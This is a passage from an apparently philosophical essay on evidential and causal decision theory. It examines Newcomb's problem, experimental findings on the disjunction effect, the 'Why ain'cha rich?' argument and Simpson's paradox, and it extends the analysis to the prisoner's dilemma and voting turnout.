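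*Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports how many people cooperated in each condition and gives the figures from a replication that Busemeyer and Matthews published in 2006.

| What the player knew | Cooperated, Shafir and Tversky | Cooperated, Busemeyer and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% | 16% |
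| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 34% |

If knowing the other player's move made no difference to how people reasoned, the figure in the last row should fall between those in the first two. It is far higher in both studies. A quarter of the participants in the original study violated the sure-thing principle by defecting when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, and cooperating when they didn't know it.

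Shafir and Tversky's explanation was that the advantages of defecting are clear only when you know the other player's move. They called one form of this *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though their choice could influence something it can't, without believing that it could.

Later results support the idea that people don't think each possibility through unless something prompts them to. Busemeyer and colleagues describe two experiments by Croson in which some players had to predict the other's move before making their own. Predicting lowered cooperation from 77.5% to 55% in one experiment and from 62.5% to 42.5% in the other. But in a sequential game that Blanco and colleagues studied, where cooperating was the best response to what players expected, predicting raised cooperation on the first move from 28% to 55%. Predicting seems to push people towards whatever pays best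 given the prediction. Busemeyer and colleagues favour models that use the mathematics of quantum theory and in which a person's thoughts about two unresolved possibilities can interfere with each other. These models are meant to fit the same numbers without assuming that anyone has a magical belief, implicit or otherwise.

The Newcomb problem came at the end of Shafir and Tversky's session. The experimenters told 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On these figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for Box B alone and 62.5 for both boxes. Of the participants, 65% took Box B alone and 35% took both.

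Neal lists several ways in which this fell short of a real Newcomb problem:

- The program didn't exist, although the participants seem to have believed in it.
- Its supposed accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, which he considers a minor fault.
- The points were worth about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than money and had little reason to question what they heard.
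- The whole session, including dozens of earlier questions, took about 40 minutes, which left little time for deliberation.
- Nobody checked whether participants thought that the program's accuracy applied to them after they had chosen.

On the last point, Ahmed speculated that participants took the program to be detecting their initial inclinations. They would know those inclinations, so EDT would have recommended both boxes. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think participants believed this about the program. As Neal describes the experiment, participants also faced only the version with hidden contents, so it didn't show that any one-boxer would have switched on learning what was in Box B.

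### Quasi-magical thinking as an explanation

According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Shafir and Tversky reasoned that without backwards causation there are no grounds for taking one box, and concluded that the 65% were thinking quasi-magically. A defender of EDT rejects that premise. If your choice is evidence of what the closed box contains, but stops being evidence once you see inside, EDT recommends taking one box before you look and both boxes after. This is the same switch that looked irrational in the prisoner's dilemma. Calling it quasi-magical presupposes that evidence of this kind is no reason to act.

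Some of the 65% may also have made the simpler mistake of thinking that their choice could affect the prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* raises this possibility about a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larson, in which 17 of 19 people took one box. People who make this mistake are reasoning causally from a false belief, which is different from quasi-magical thinking.

Tversky and Shafir's other explanation fits Newcomb's problem less well. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* describes people who have one good reason to accept an option if an event occurs and a different good reason if it doesn't, but no clear reason when they don't know the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the extra $1,000 is the reason for taking both boxes whether or not the million is there.

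Neal applies all this only to people who one-box on intuition, not to those who have worked out what EDT recommends. Some intuitive one-boxers probably do think as he describes, though we can't tell from the experiments how many. Ahmed doesn't think this way, since he says his choice would have no effect on the box and gives a reason for one-boxing anyway.

### Two-boxing without causal reasoning

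Intuitive two-boxers may also be reasoning in a way that doesn't support Neal's argument. Someone facing the boxes in Toronto might think, "What I do isn't evidence of what other people here do." They would then consider the box equally likely to be full whichever act they chose, so by EDT they should take both. Their choice would match premise 3 but wouldn't support causal reasoning, because they have denied typicality.

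Neal stipulates that you see yourself as typical, but readers may not keep to this when they imagine the case. People tend to ignore a single draw from an urn but generalise freely from their own personality and attitudes, and it is hard to guess which they would do with the boxes.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* includes a question that helps separate the two kinds of two-boxer. Suppose you have made your choice and forgotten it. A causal decision theorist who accepts that one-boxing is evidence of a full box should hope to learn that they took one box, since they would then probably be rich. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, calls an act's value as news its *auspiciousness* and its value as a choice its *efficacy*, and thinks people feel torn about Newcomb's problem because the two conflict. But the study found that ordinary two-boxers don't make this distinction.

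The finding concerns the standard problem, and people may have answered the question about news in a way that matched their choice. Still, it suggests that many two-boxers don't see one-boxing as good news. If so, they reach CDT's answer without the reasoning that Neal wants to build on. A better test for the impersonal problem would ask participants how likely the box is to be full given each choice. Only those who gave a clearly higher probability for one-boxing, and still took both boxes, would support his premise. Joyce and Neal would meet this condition, so some people do have the causal intuition, but we don't know how common it is among people without a theory to defend.

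### Electric outlets and stun guns

Some everyday intuitions seem to count against CDT. Elga's (2020) *Newcomb University* presents one as a short play. Professor Causey shows a possible donor, Ms Neutra, around a laboratory and sticks his finger into every electrical outlet they pass. He gets a painful shock each time, while people who leave the outlets alone get none. He says he does this to reduce the number of shocks he receives. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether they will touch it, and sets itself accordingly.

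| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Shock | Pleasant melody |
| Don't touch | Slightly stronger shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in both columns, so CDT recommends it. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the stronger shock. New students and cats mostly avoid the outlets and are unharmed, while experts in causal decision theory keep hurting themselves. Neutra thinks Causey is being irrational, and many readers will agree with her.

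A week later Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who is committed to minimising the shocks that other people receive and who prepares to fire a stun gun at her. Last week, a device in the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks. Evidentia reasons that Neutra's total will almost certainly be one if she fires and 20 if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and tries to say so, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Either answer would convince Evidentia that firing is pointless, and the device would have predicted that someone who would be convinced wouldn't fire. She is refusing free information, as in the gene case, but here someone else suffers for it.

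Neutra also points out that she shares Evidentia's goal, would still object if she had all of Evidentia's evidence, and knows something Evidentia doesn't. It seems perverse to ignore the wishes of a better-informed person who wants what you want, but Evidentia is not persuaded. When an administrator announces that the device actually scanned Neutra, the roles reverse. Evidentia then agrees that the kind and rational thing would be for Neutra to shock her, but hopes that Neutra won't.

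Neutra calls both professors irrational, but Elga disagrees. He holds that the two choices are the same apart from "window dressing", so anyone who condemns Causey for touching should approve of Evidentia for firing. He conjectures that the details distort our intuitions in at least one of the cases. For instance, we may suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones. If Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, touching them would be irrational under CDT too. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory need both an attractive argument for their answer and an explanation of why the opposite answer is tempting.

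Neal tries to do this for one-boxing by appealing to obscure causes and quasi-magical thinking. Neither seems to be at work in the outlets case. The arrangement is easy to picture, apart from how the scanners can be so accurate. Neutra can see that people who touch the outlets get shocked and people who don't are fine, and she bases her judgement on that.

In an impersonal version of the case, the building would set every outlet the same way, according to what most visitors would do. If most would touch, those who touch get a shock and those who refrain get a stronger one. If most wouldn't, those who touch hear the melody and the others get nothing. Neutra would never see anyone do better by refraining, and Causey's habit would look much less foolish, even though touching might still be a sign that most people touch. The intuition against Causey therefore doesn't threaten premise 3, but it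 makes the step from premise 3 to premise 4 harder to justify, because a person could reasonably touch the impersonal outlets and avoid the ones that scan individuals.

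## Whether one-boxers end up richer

Ms Neutra condemned Professor Causey because she could see that people who left the outlets alone did better. One-boxers make the same argument about money. Most of them leave with $1 million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000, so they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper answered this challenge in 1978, and Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from it. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. It has force because everyone can know in advance which choice has the better average return. If people want only money, it seems odd to call a rule rational when it foreseeably leaves them with less.

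### One population and two

The challenge fails within a single impersonal problem. The predictor fills every opaque box or none, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers either way. Neal notes that this holds even though the two-boxers expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich. Each group takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority chose, so one group is wrong about the majority.

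The one-boxers' lead returns if we pool populations. Suppose 1,000 people play in each of the two invented towns described earlier, where R is 0.8 and every box is full in the first town and empty in the second.

| | One-boxers | Average winnings | Two-boxers | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| Second town | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Both together | 1,000 | $800,000 | 1,000 | $201,000 |

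Two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers within each town but $599,000 less overall. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. A hospital can have better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases, yet a worse overall rate, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases. Here, 80% of the one-boxers live in the town with full boxes, compared with 20% of the two-boxers. One-boxers therefore get $600,000 more on average from the boxes, minus the $1,000 they each leave behind.

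A patient choosing between the hospitals should compare survival rates for cases like their own, since their choice won't change how ill they already are. A causal decision theorist treats the boxes the same way. If we weight the two populations equally for both acts, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, which are CDT's values at even odds. The unadjusted averages in the bottom row are EDT's values. The two theories therefore disagree about whether to adjust for the population, as they did about adjusting for Susan's lesion.

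Naming the paradox doesn't settle that disagreement. Comparing people within each town answers the causal question of what difference an act makes. As with the sure-thing principle, a defender of EDT can accept the result for each town and still use the pooled averages when the town is unknown.

Still, the pooled averages don't show what anyone won in a single impersonal problem, which has only one population. Even with several populations, the averages depend on which ones we pool. If we pool nine populations with full boxes and one with empty boxes, the one-boxers' lead falls to about $280,000. If we pool only populations with full boxes, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead again. The original challenge came from people who had actually won the money, but in the impersonal problem no one-boxer gets a million that others in the same population don't get.

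### Rich one-boxers in a single population

In the standard problem, one-boxers are richer within one population. This looks like a real difference, but if the predictor relies on categories, the same reversal occurs inside the population. In Neal's example with a large and a small group, where the predictor is right about 77% of both kinds of chooser, the average winnings are approximately:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
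|---|---|---|
| Large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers average $1,000 more in each group. One-boxers average far more overall because most of them belong to the small group, where every box is full. Anyone who dismisses the pooled averages for two towns but is impressed by the bottom row here needs to explain why it matters that these groups live in the same place.

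One possible explanation is that a participant in the standard problem can inspect the bottom row but not the others, because the record of past players is public and the categories may be secret. That makes it easier to see that one-boxers are richer, but it doesn't change why they are. A participant who knows that the predictor uses categories can infer that the other rows exist, even without knowing what they contain.

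The comparison within categories becomes less informative as the predictor improves. A more accurate predictor needs categories whose members nearly all choose alike, so a category of mostly one-boxers contains few two-boxers to compare them with. If the predictor were always right, no category would contain both. We could still argue that a one-boxer would have gained another $1,000 by taking both boxes, but we could not point to anyone in the same category who did. Neal's diagnosis is therefore easier to accept at an accuracy of 0.77 than at 0.99.

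In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares the dispute to a choice between experiments. If we vary only the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we let the prediction vary along with the act, one-boxers average more, but this experiment measures a correlation rather than the act's effect. A third experiment varies the *decision theory* a person follows and gives the predictor a chance to respond. Following a theory that recommends one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, so a person could favour such a theory on causal grounds.

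Greene's third experiment separates predictors that may detect which decision theory you follow, such as one that scans your brain, from predictors that cannot. In the impersonal problem, changing your theory would not affect what is in your box, because the predictor based its estimate on other people. The same is true in a standard problem where the predictor looks only at your height and birthplace. So someone who one-boxes to be the kind of person who finds a full box has no reason to one-box in either case. For them, two-boxing in the impersonal problem carries over to standard problems where the prediction is based only on categories like these, but not to every standard problem.

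The transfer is less secure for someone impressed by the record itself, since the impersonal problem has no such record. To persuade them, Neal must also argue that the record has the structure of Simpson's paradox, and they must agree that the comparison within categories is the one that matters.

### Unequal opportunities

Causalists usually reply that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. Lewis writes that when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to do well, and he calls such people "pre-rewarded" because their choice doesn't cause the reward. Neal gives a similar reply for a smoker with cancer who is asked why they are dying if they are so smart. The smoker can answer that they have the lesion through no fault of their own.

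Schwarz imagines a dinner where supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence that its members make better choices. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), gives an example closer to the original problem. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes much richer despite wasting $1,000 a month. Wells argues that a predictor who scans for a neural property common among one-boxers creates the same unequal opportunities.

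The analogy shows that one group can end up richer for reasons other than better choices. It doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational, because people in the analogy know their eye colour. Blue's choice gives Blue no evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes there. But a participant in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether they have the neural property.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Erica thinks comparing two people's winnings is fair if they had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Gallow notes that Ahmed holds this view too. Erica can therefore compare herself with Chloe, but not with Fred, who saw $1 million in a transparent box and left the $1,000 next to it. To remove luck, she considers average winnings over many rounds. At R =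 0.9, she averages $900,000 and Chloe averages $101,000, which match the values EDT assigns to their choices.

Chloe, a two-boxer, answers that a fair comparison must give one-boxers and two-boxers equally full boxes. Over many rounds, the million is there 10% of the time for her. Someone who always took one box in those same rounds would average $100,000, which is $1,000 less than she does.

This test also has difficulties. In another of Gallow's games, the predictor guesses which of two doors you will choose and puts $100 behind the other. It is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 in the same rounds by choosing the white one. The same is true with the doors reversed, so both choices fail Chloe's test. She eventually concludes that rationality is connected with the wealth people create, not the wealth they end up with.

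In the impersonal problem, the result depends on whether the city stays the same from round to round. If Erica and Chloe always play in the same city, with the same prediction, Chloe finishes every round $1,000 ahead. Erica overtakes her only if they play in many cities and each usually comes from a city where most people choose as she does. This second long run adds no independent support for EDT. A defender of EDT will prefer it because it reflects the participant's uncertainty about the city, but EDT's calculation already uses that uncertainty.

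Lewis didn't expect the causalist reply to persuade his opponents. He tried to construct a similar problem for EDT, in which a predictor leaves a million for anyone it expects to make the choice EDT condemns. This fails if the agent knows about the reward, because making that choice is then evidence of getting the million, and EDT recommends it. Followers of CDT can knowingly face a problem that rewards the choice they consider irrational, but Lewis concluded that neither side could use this difference to refute the other.

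A single impersonal problem comes close to what Lewis wanted. All the participants have the same options, and their boxes hold the same amounts. They also know in advance that anyone who takes one box will leave with $1,000 less than anyone who takes both. A defender of EDT can reply that what matters is how much they should expect to win after each choice, not how they compare with their neighbours. This reply is consistent, but a defender who gives it can no longer argue for one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. Wells makes a similar point about arguments that appeal to expected returns. If expected return is defined as EDT defines it, telling people to maximise it assumes that EDT is correct.

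Ahmed gives another argument against the reply about opportunities in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019). In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of their own accord, but a mechanism would have made them do it if they had wavered. Many philosophers say that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says so can't also excuse two-boxers on the ground that they had no opportunity to win more. His argument doesn't apply to people who reject that view of Frankfurt cases.

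### A fair game that EDT loses

Causalists have also looked for cases in which everyone has the same opportunities but followers of EDT do worse. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. Ahmed and Price object that it is subtly incoherent, and Wells, who rejects EDT, agrees that the argument fails.

In Wells's own case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A reliable predictor has guessed which you will do and set a light. The predictor turned the light on if the box held the cheque and the predictor expected you to take the box for free, and turned it off if the box held the invoice and the predictor expected you to pay. Otherwise the predictor tossed another coin to set the light. You can look at the light for free before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

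For simplicity, suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the cheque, which leaves you $3,000 ahead. Taking it for free carries a one-in-three chance of the invoice and has an expected value of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying has an expected loss of about $3,667, and taking it for free has a certain loss of $4,000. EDT therefore recommends paying $3,000 for the box whether the light is on or off.

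A follower of EDT who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 a round on average. Both have an even chance of getting the cheque, so Wells concludes that EDT gives worse advice.

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. It identifies four problems that his example could represent and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four. Wells accepts that followers of EDT would do equally well if they could commit beforehand to taking the box for free, but answers that followers of CDT don't need to commit to anything.

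*Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse. But Weatherson also observes that, for almost any two theories, someone can find a case where one does better on average. This suggests that doing better in one game is weak evidence for a theory unless we can also explain why that game is a fair test.

### "You could have done better"

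Two-boxers can point out in turn that, whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and could have known this when they chose. Neal thinks this criticism clearly applies in the impersonal problem, where one-boxers can't reply that they ended up richer.

He is less sure about a lesion that affects people's decision rules. By his standards, people without the lesion are less likely to reason well about smoking, so they could have done better only through an unusual effort. The same doubt applies to the impersonal problem if a common influence leads most people to take one box. They were free to take both, but the reasoning that would have led them to may have been just as unusual.

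The charge also depends on the dominance argument, which some two-boxers don't accept. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle because they think it has counterexamples. They still recommend taking both boxes, but they rely on a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

In his 2014 book, Ahmed tried to show that the charge applies to CDT as well. His game, *Newcomb insurance*, has two stages. In the first, you take one box or two, as usual, but the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take it alone. In the second, before you open anything, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. The total payoffs are:

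| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose R is 0.8. Once you have chosen your boxes, betting that the prediction was right has an expected gain of $5 (0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75), and betting that it was wrong has an expected loss of $5. Both theories therefore recommend betting that it was right. But whatever the predictor expected, any plan that includes this bet pays $50 less than the plan with the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. For example, taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong always pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that it was right.

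So a follower of CDT could have done better too. The same is true of a follower of EDT, who takes one box, bets that the prediction was right and expects $85. Ahmed accepts this because he wants to show only that the charge gives no reason to prefer CDT.

A causalist might answer that the better plan wasn't really available. When the time came to bet, someone who had taken both boxes would still want to bet that the prediction was right, so they would have had to commit to the other bet in advance. Wells rejects a similar excuse when defenders of EDT offer it for his coin game. But he can point out that followers of CDT avoid the loss in his game without any commitment, whereas followers of both CDT and EDT end up with an inferior plan in Ahmed's.

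Neal replies that nobody could run Newcomb insurance by ordinary means. If you use CDT to choose a plan for both stages, two plans remain after you discard the inferior ones, and both involve betting that the prediction was wrong. The one-box plan always pays $75, while the two-box plan is worth 200p − 25 dollars, where p is your probability that the predictor expected you to take one box. As you settle on both boxes, p falls towards 0.2 and the two-box plan is worth only about $15, so you switch to one box. But as you settle on one box, p rises towards 0.8 and the two-box plan is worth about $135, so you switch back.

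Neal imagines a display that shows your current choice, a button that changes it and a hidden timer that eventually makes it final. You would keep pressing the button and spend about half the time on each choice. Your final choice would depend on exactly when you last pressed the button, which would depend on things like whether your chair was uncomfortable or you had started thinking about dinner. A predictor that sorts people into categories couldn't predict that choice with 0.8 accuracy. The organisers could forbid randomising, but for these participants that would amount to forbidding them to use CDT, which the game is supposed to test.

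Such a participant would also have a reason to change their bet. If their final choice is effectively a coin toss, the prediction has an even chance of being right, and betting that it was wrong has an expected gain of $25. If they changed their bet, they would be following one of the two better plans, and Ahmed's version of the charge would no longer apply to them.

But not everyone who follows CDT would keep switching. Some would foresee that they will bet on the prediction being right, and would compare only the two plans that end with that bet. Whichever choice they lean towards then looks better, so they settle on the one they initially thought the predictor expected. Neal doubts that a first impression should decide the matter, but doesn't pursue the point. A predictor using categories might predict these people well enough, and Ahmed's argument depends on such people. Neal has shown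 that many followers of CDT couldn't face Newcomb insurance as Ahmed describes it, but hasn't ruled out that some could.

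## Voting and the prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb insurance may need a predictor that nobody could build, but people often face a choice at the same time as someone much like them. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that this can be enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and he called prisoner's dilemmas the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's problem available. If he is right, they could be a problem for Neal, because many people think that you should cooperate with a partner and vote in elections, which correspond to taking one box.

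### From the boxes to the dilemma

Lewis gives the dilemma Newcomb's prizes. You and a partner are in separate rooms, and each of you can take $1,000 or leave it. If you leave it, you get nothing for doing so, but your partner receives $1 million. Your own winnings are:

| | Your partner leaves the $1,000 | Your partner takes it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

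These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and here too nothing you do affects whether you get the million. The only difference is that the million depends on what your partner does rather than on what someone predicted you would do.

Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody has to make the prediction at all. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* support a prediction about you. One such process is putting a replica of you in the same situation and seeing what it does. Replicas can be good or bad, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same decision, such as your partner.

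EDT can recommend leaving the $1,000 even if your partner is a poor replica of you. Lewis averages the probability that your partner makes the same choice as you given that you take the money and the probability of a match given that you leave it. EDT recommends leaving it if this average exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. If your partner is too unlike you to reach that threshold, EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) both recommend taking the money. Lewis would take it however alike the two of you were.

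Bermúdez has raised two objections to this argument. The first is that Lewis removes the outcomes that make the dilemma puzzling. If you are nearly certain that your partner will do what you do, you can ignore the outcomes in which only one of you takes the money, and these are the ones that tempt and frighten the players. But Lewis's argument doesn't require near-certainty. If you think a match has a probability of 0.6 whatever you do, a mismatch still has a probability of 0.4, and EDT and CDT already disagree.

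Bermúdez later argued that the dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which by definition a player doesn't know what the other will choose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the act and the prediction are probabilistically dependent. Neal calls this a terminological dispute that doesn't affect what the players should do. His reply seems right, because you can be ignorant of someone's choice without thinking that it is independent of yours. You may have no evidence about your partner's choice until you notice what you are about to do, which is itself evidence about it.

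The tickle defence raises a more serious doubt. If a shared inclination leads both players to take the money, each can notice it before choosing, and the choice then adds no evidence about the other player. Ahmed answers that the players may share a way of *deliberating*. You can know your beliefs, desires and inclination at every stage and still not know what you will conclude. Until you do, your choice is evidence of what the other player will conclude by similar reasoning.

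### A partner who would predict anyone equally well

Neal agrees with Lewis and Ahmed that EDT and CDT conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks it resembles the impersonal problem more than the standard one. In his version, Alice and Sue have broken into their employer's payment system, and each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the last morning, each learns that she can replace the payment she authorised with one of $1,000 to herself. They have no concern for each other, and they will flee to different countries and never meet again. Cooperating means leaving the payment alone, and defecting means replacing it.

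If Sue is a rough replica of Alice, she is an equally good replica of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. Her choice would support the same prediction about all of them, so nothing in the situation supports a prediction specific to Alice.

Suppose a share q of a population of embezzlers would cooperate, and the embezzlers are paired at random. Cooperators then meet a cooperator with probability q, and defectors meet a defector with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they did for a predictor with only one category, so anyone who knows q should defect under EDT as well as CDT. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue only because Alice doesn't know q. If she considers herself typical, her cooperating is evidence that q is higher.

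To measure the effect, Neal describes Alice's initial beliefs about q with a *Beta(a, a) distribution*. This roughly represents what she would know after seeing 2a embezzlers in this position, half of whom cooperated. A low a means that she knows little, and at a = 1 she considers every value of q equally likely. Before she takes her own choice into account, the probability that Sue cooperates is 1/2. Her choice then counts as one more observation:

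Pr(Sue cooperates | Alice cooperates) = (a + 1)/(2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2)

Pr(Sue cooperates | Alice defects) = a/(2a + 1) = 1/2 − 1/(4a + 2)

Cooperating therefore raises the probability of getting the million by 2/(4a + 2) compared with defecting. EDT recommends it if that increase is worth more than $1,000:

1,000,000 × 2/(4a + 2) > 1,000, which gives a < 499.5

If Alice starts out knowing almost nothing, with a = 1, cooperating has an expected value of about $667,000 and defecting about $334,000. At a = 100, the values are about $502,500 and $498,500. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation until she has the equivalent of almost 1,000 earlier cases, evenly divided between cooperation and defection.

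The two match probabilities are equal here because the prior is symmetrical, but in most dilemmas they would differ. Neal considers a case in which the other player matches you with probability 0.2 if you cooperate and 0.9 if you defect. These probabilities average 0.55, so EDT recommends cooperating, with an expected value of $200,000 against $101,000. In a Newcomb problem with the same probabilities, following EDT would mean leaving $1,000 behind while thinking it 80% likely that the other box was empty. Neal suspects that fewer people would do that than would cooperate in the matching dilemma. If so, something other than the probabilities affects how people see the two cases.

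Like one-boxers in the impersonal problem, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors within a single population, and do better on average only if we pool several populations. But two followers of CDT each get $1,000 when they could each have had $1 million, which makes Neal's recommendation uncomfortable. He attributes the discomfort to a moral intuition that the players shouldn't be completely indifferent to each other.

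### The puzzle of turnout

Elections involve the same conflict between what an act brings about and what it indicates. Dowding's *Is it Rational to Vote?* sets out the usual account, on which voting is worthwhile only if pB > C. Here p is the probability that your vote decides the result, B is the benefit to you if your side wins, and C is the cost of voting. Millions of people vote even though, in a large electorate, p is so small that a voter may be more likely to die on the way to the polls than to decide the result.

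Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan offered an explanation in 2007 that involves no evidential reasoning. If you think that victory for your side would benefit other people, and you care about them, B grows with the population. The probability of deciding the election shrinks in proportion to the number of voters, so the two effects cancel out. Suppose a country has 20 million people and 10 million voters, and your vote has a one in 10 million chance of being decisive. You think that the better candidate is worth $500 to each person, and you value a dollar for a stranger as much as five cents for yourself. The expected value of your vote is then:

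(20,000,000 × $500 × 0.05) / 10,000,000 = $50

For an altruist, voting could easily be worth an hour's effort. For a purely selfish voter, the same vote is worth a two-hundredth of a cent. CDT can recommend voting to altruists because it allows them to care about anything their acts might cause.

The explanation depends heavily on p, the chance that a vote is decisive. Dowding, reviewing earlier altruistic accounts, reports an estimate of 0.00006 for an American presidential election in which each voter has a probability of exactly 0.5 of choosing a given candidate. If that probability is 0.499 instead, p falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. This figure assumes that you know to three decimal places how voters lean, and only with such knowledge would it seem to ruin the altruist's calculation. If you know only that a candidate's share of 10 million votes will fall between 45% and 55%, with each result in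 that range equally likely, the chance of an exact tie is about one in a million. Uncertainty about the electorate thus makes a vote more likely to matter causally, and it also makes a vote evidence about other people.

The altruistic argument is much weaker where the result is not in doubt. *Go Vote!* (Brian 2008), a blog post written on the day of an American presidential election, accepts that voting requires some altruism but objects that the model makes "fairly heroic assumptions". The model also doesn't explain why so many Americans should vote, and the post looks for a reason that would apply in all 50 states. A sense of duty would also apply everywhere. According to Dowding, voters say in surveys that they want to express a preference, help their candidate and do what they ought to do, and few mention the chance of casting the deciding vote.

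### A referendum in place of the boxes

To isolate the disagreement between the theories, Neal assumes that voters are selfish and imagines a referendum that passes only if more than half of all *eligible* voters vote yes. Opponents can stay at home, since abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Suppose that the policy would be worth $1 million to you and that voting would cost you $1,000.

| | More than half vote yes | Fewer than half vote yes |
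|---|---|---|
| You vote yes | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| You stay at home | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Every payoff is $1,000 lower than in the impersonal problem, which doesn't change what either theory recommends. The million again depends on whether q, here the share of eligible people who vote yes, is above one half. Your vote could tip the result, but the chance is negligible. Voting matches the impersonal problem more closely than the prisoner's dilemma does, because in the prisoner's dilemma your prize depends on a single person rather than a majority.

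One difference is that participants in the impersonal problem know that q is either R or 1 − R, while voters may have no such information. To see how much this matters, we can use Neal's Beta(a, a) prior for the referendum, though he doesn't. The table gives probabilities for each of your two acts.

| a | Partner cooperates, if you do | Partner cooperates, if you don't | Yes wins, if you vote | Yes wins, if you don't |
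|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.588 | 0.412 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.491 |

Your choice remains significant for much longer in the referendum. The gap between the last two columns is roughly 1/√(πa), which shrinks far more slowly than the dilemma's gap of 1/(2a + 1). When you know a lot and the electorate seems evenly balanced, most of your probability for q lies close to one half, so even a slight shift moves a noticeable amount of it past that point. With these stakes, EDT recommends voting until a reaches about 318,000, equivalent to more than 600,000 earlier decisions.

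This holds only for a balanced electorate. Suppose you had seen 1,000 earlier decisions, of which 400 were votes for yes. The chance that yes will win is then less than one in a billion whether or not you vote, and EDT agrees with CDT that a selfish person should stay at home.

Your vote is also more naturally evidence about the policy's supporters than about the whole electorate. When 70% of eligible people support the policy, about 71% of them must vote for it if it is to pass. A supporter who expects supporter turnout to be far from that figure has little evidential reason to vote, even if the policy is popular.

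### Voting because people like you will vote

The political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed in 1991 that evidential reasoning explains turnout. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of notes by graduate students, he compared it to intercepting a colleague on the way to work. If you and your colleague have nearly the same preferences, you can work out which route to watch by asking which one you would take. Similarly, if you tend to vote, people with your interests probably do too, and there are enough of them to affect the result. Grafstein also argued formally that voters who reason this way would turn out at roughly the observed rates. Ahmed made a shorter case for evidential voting in 2014.

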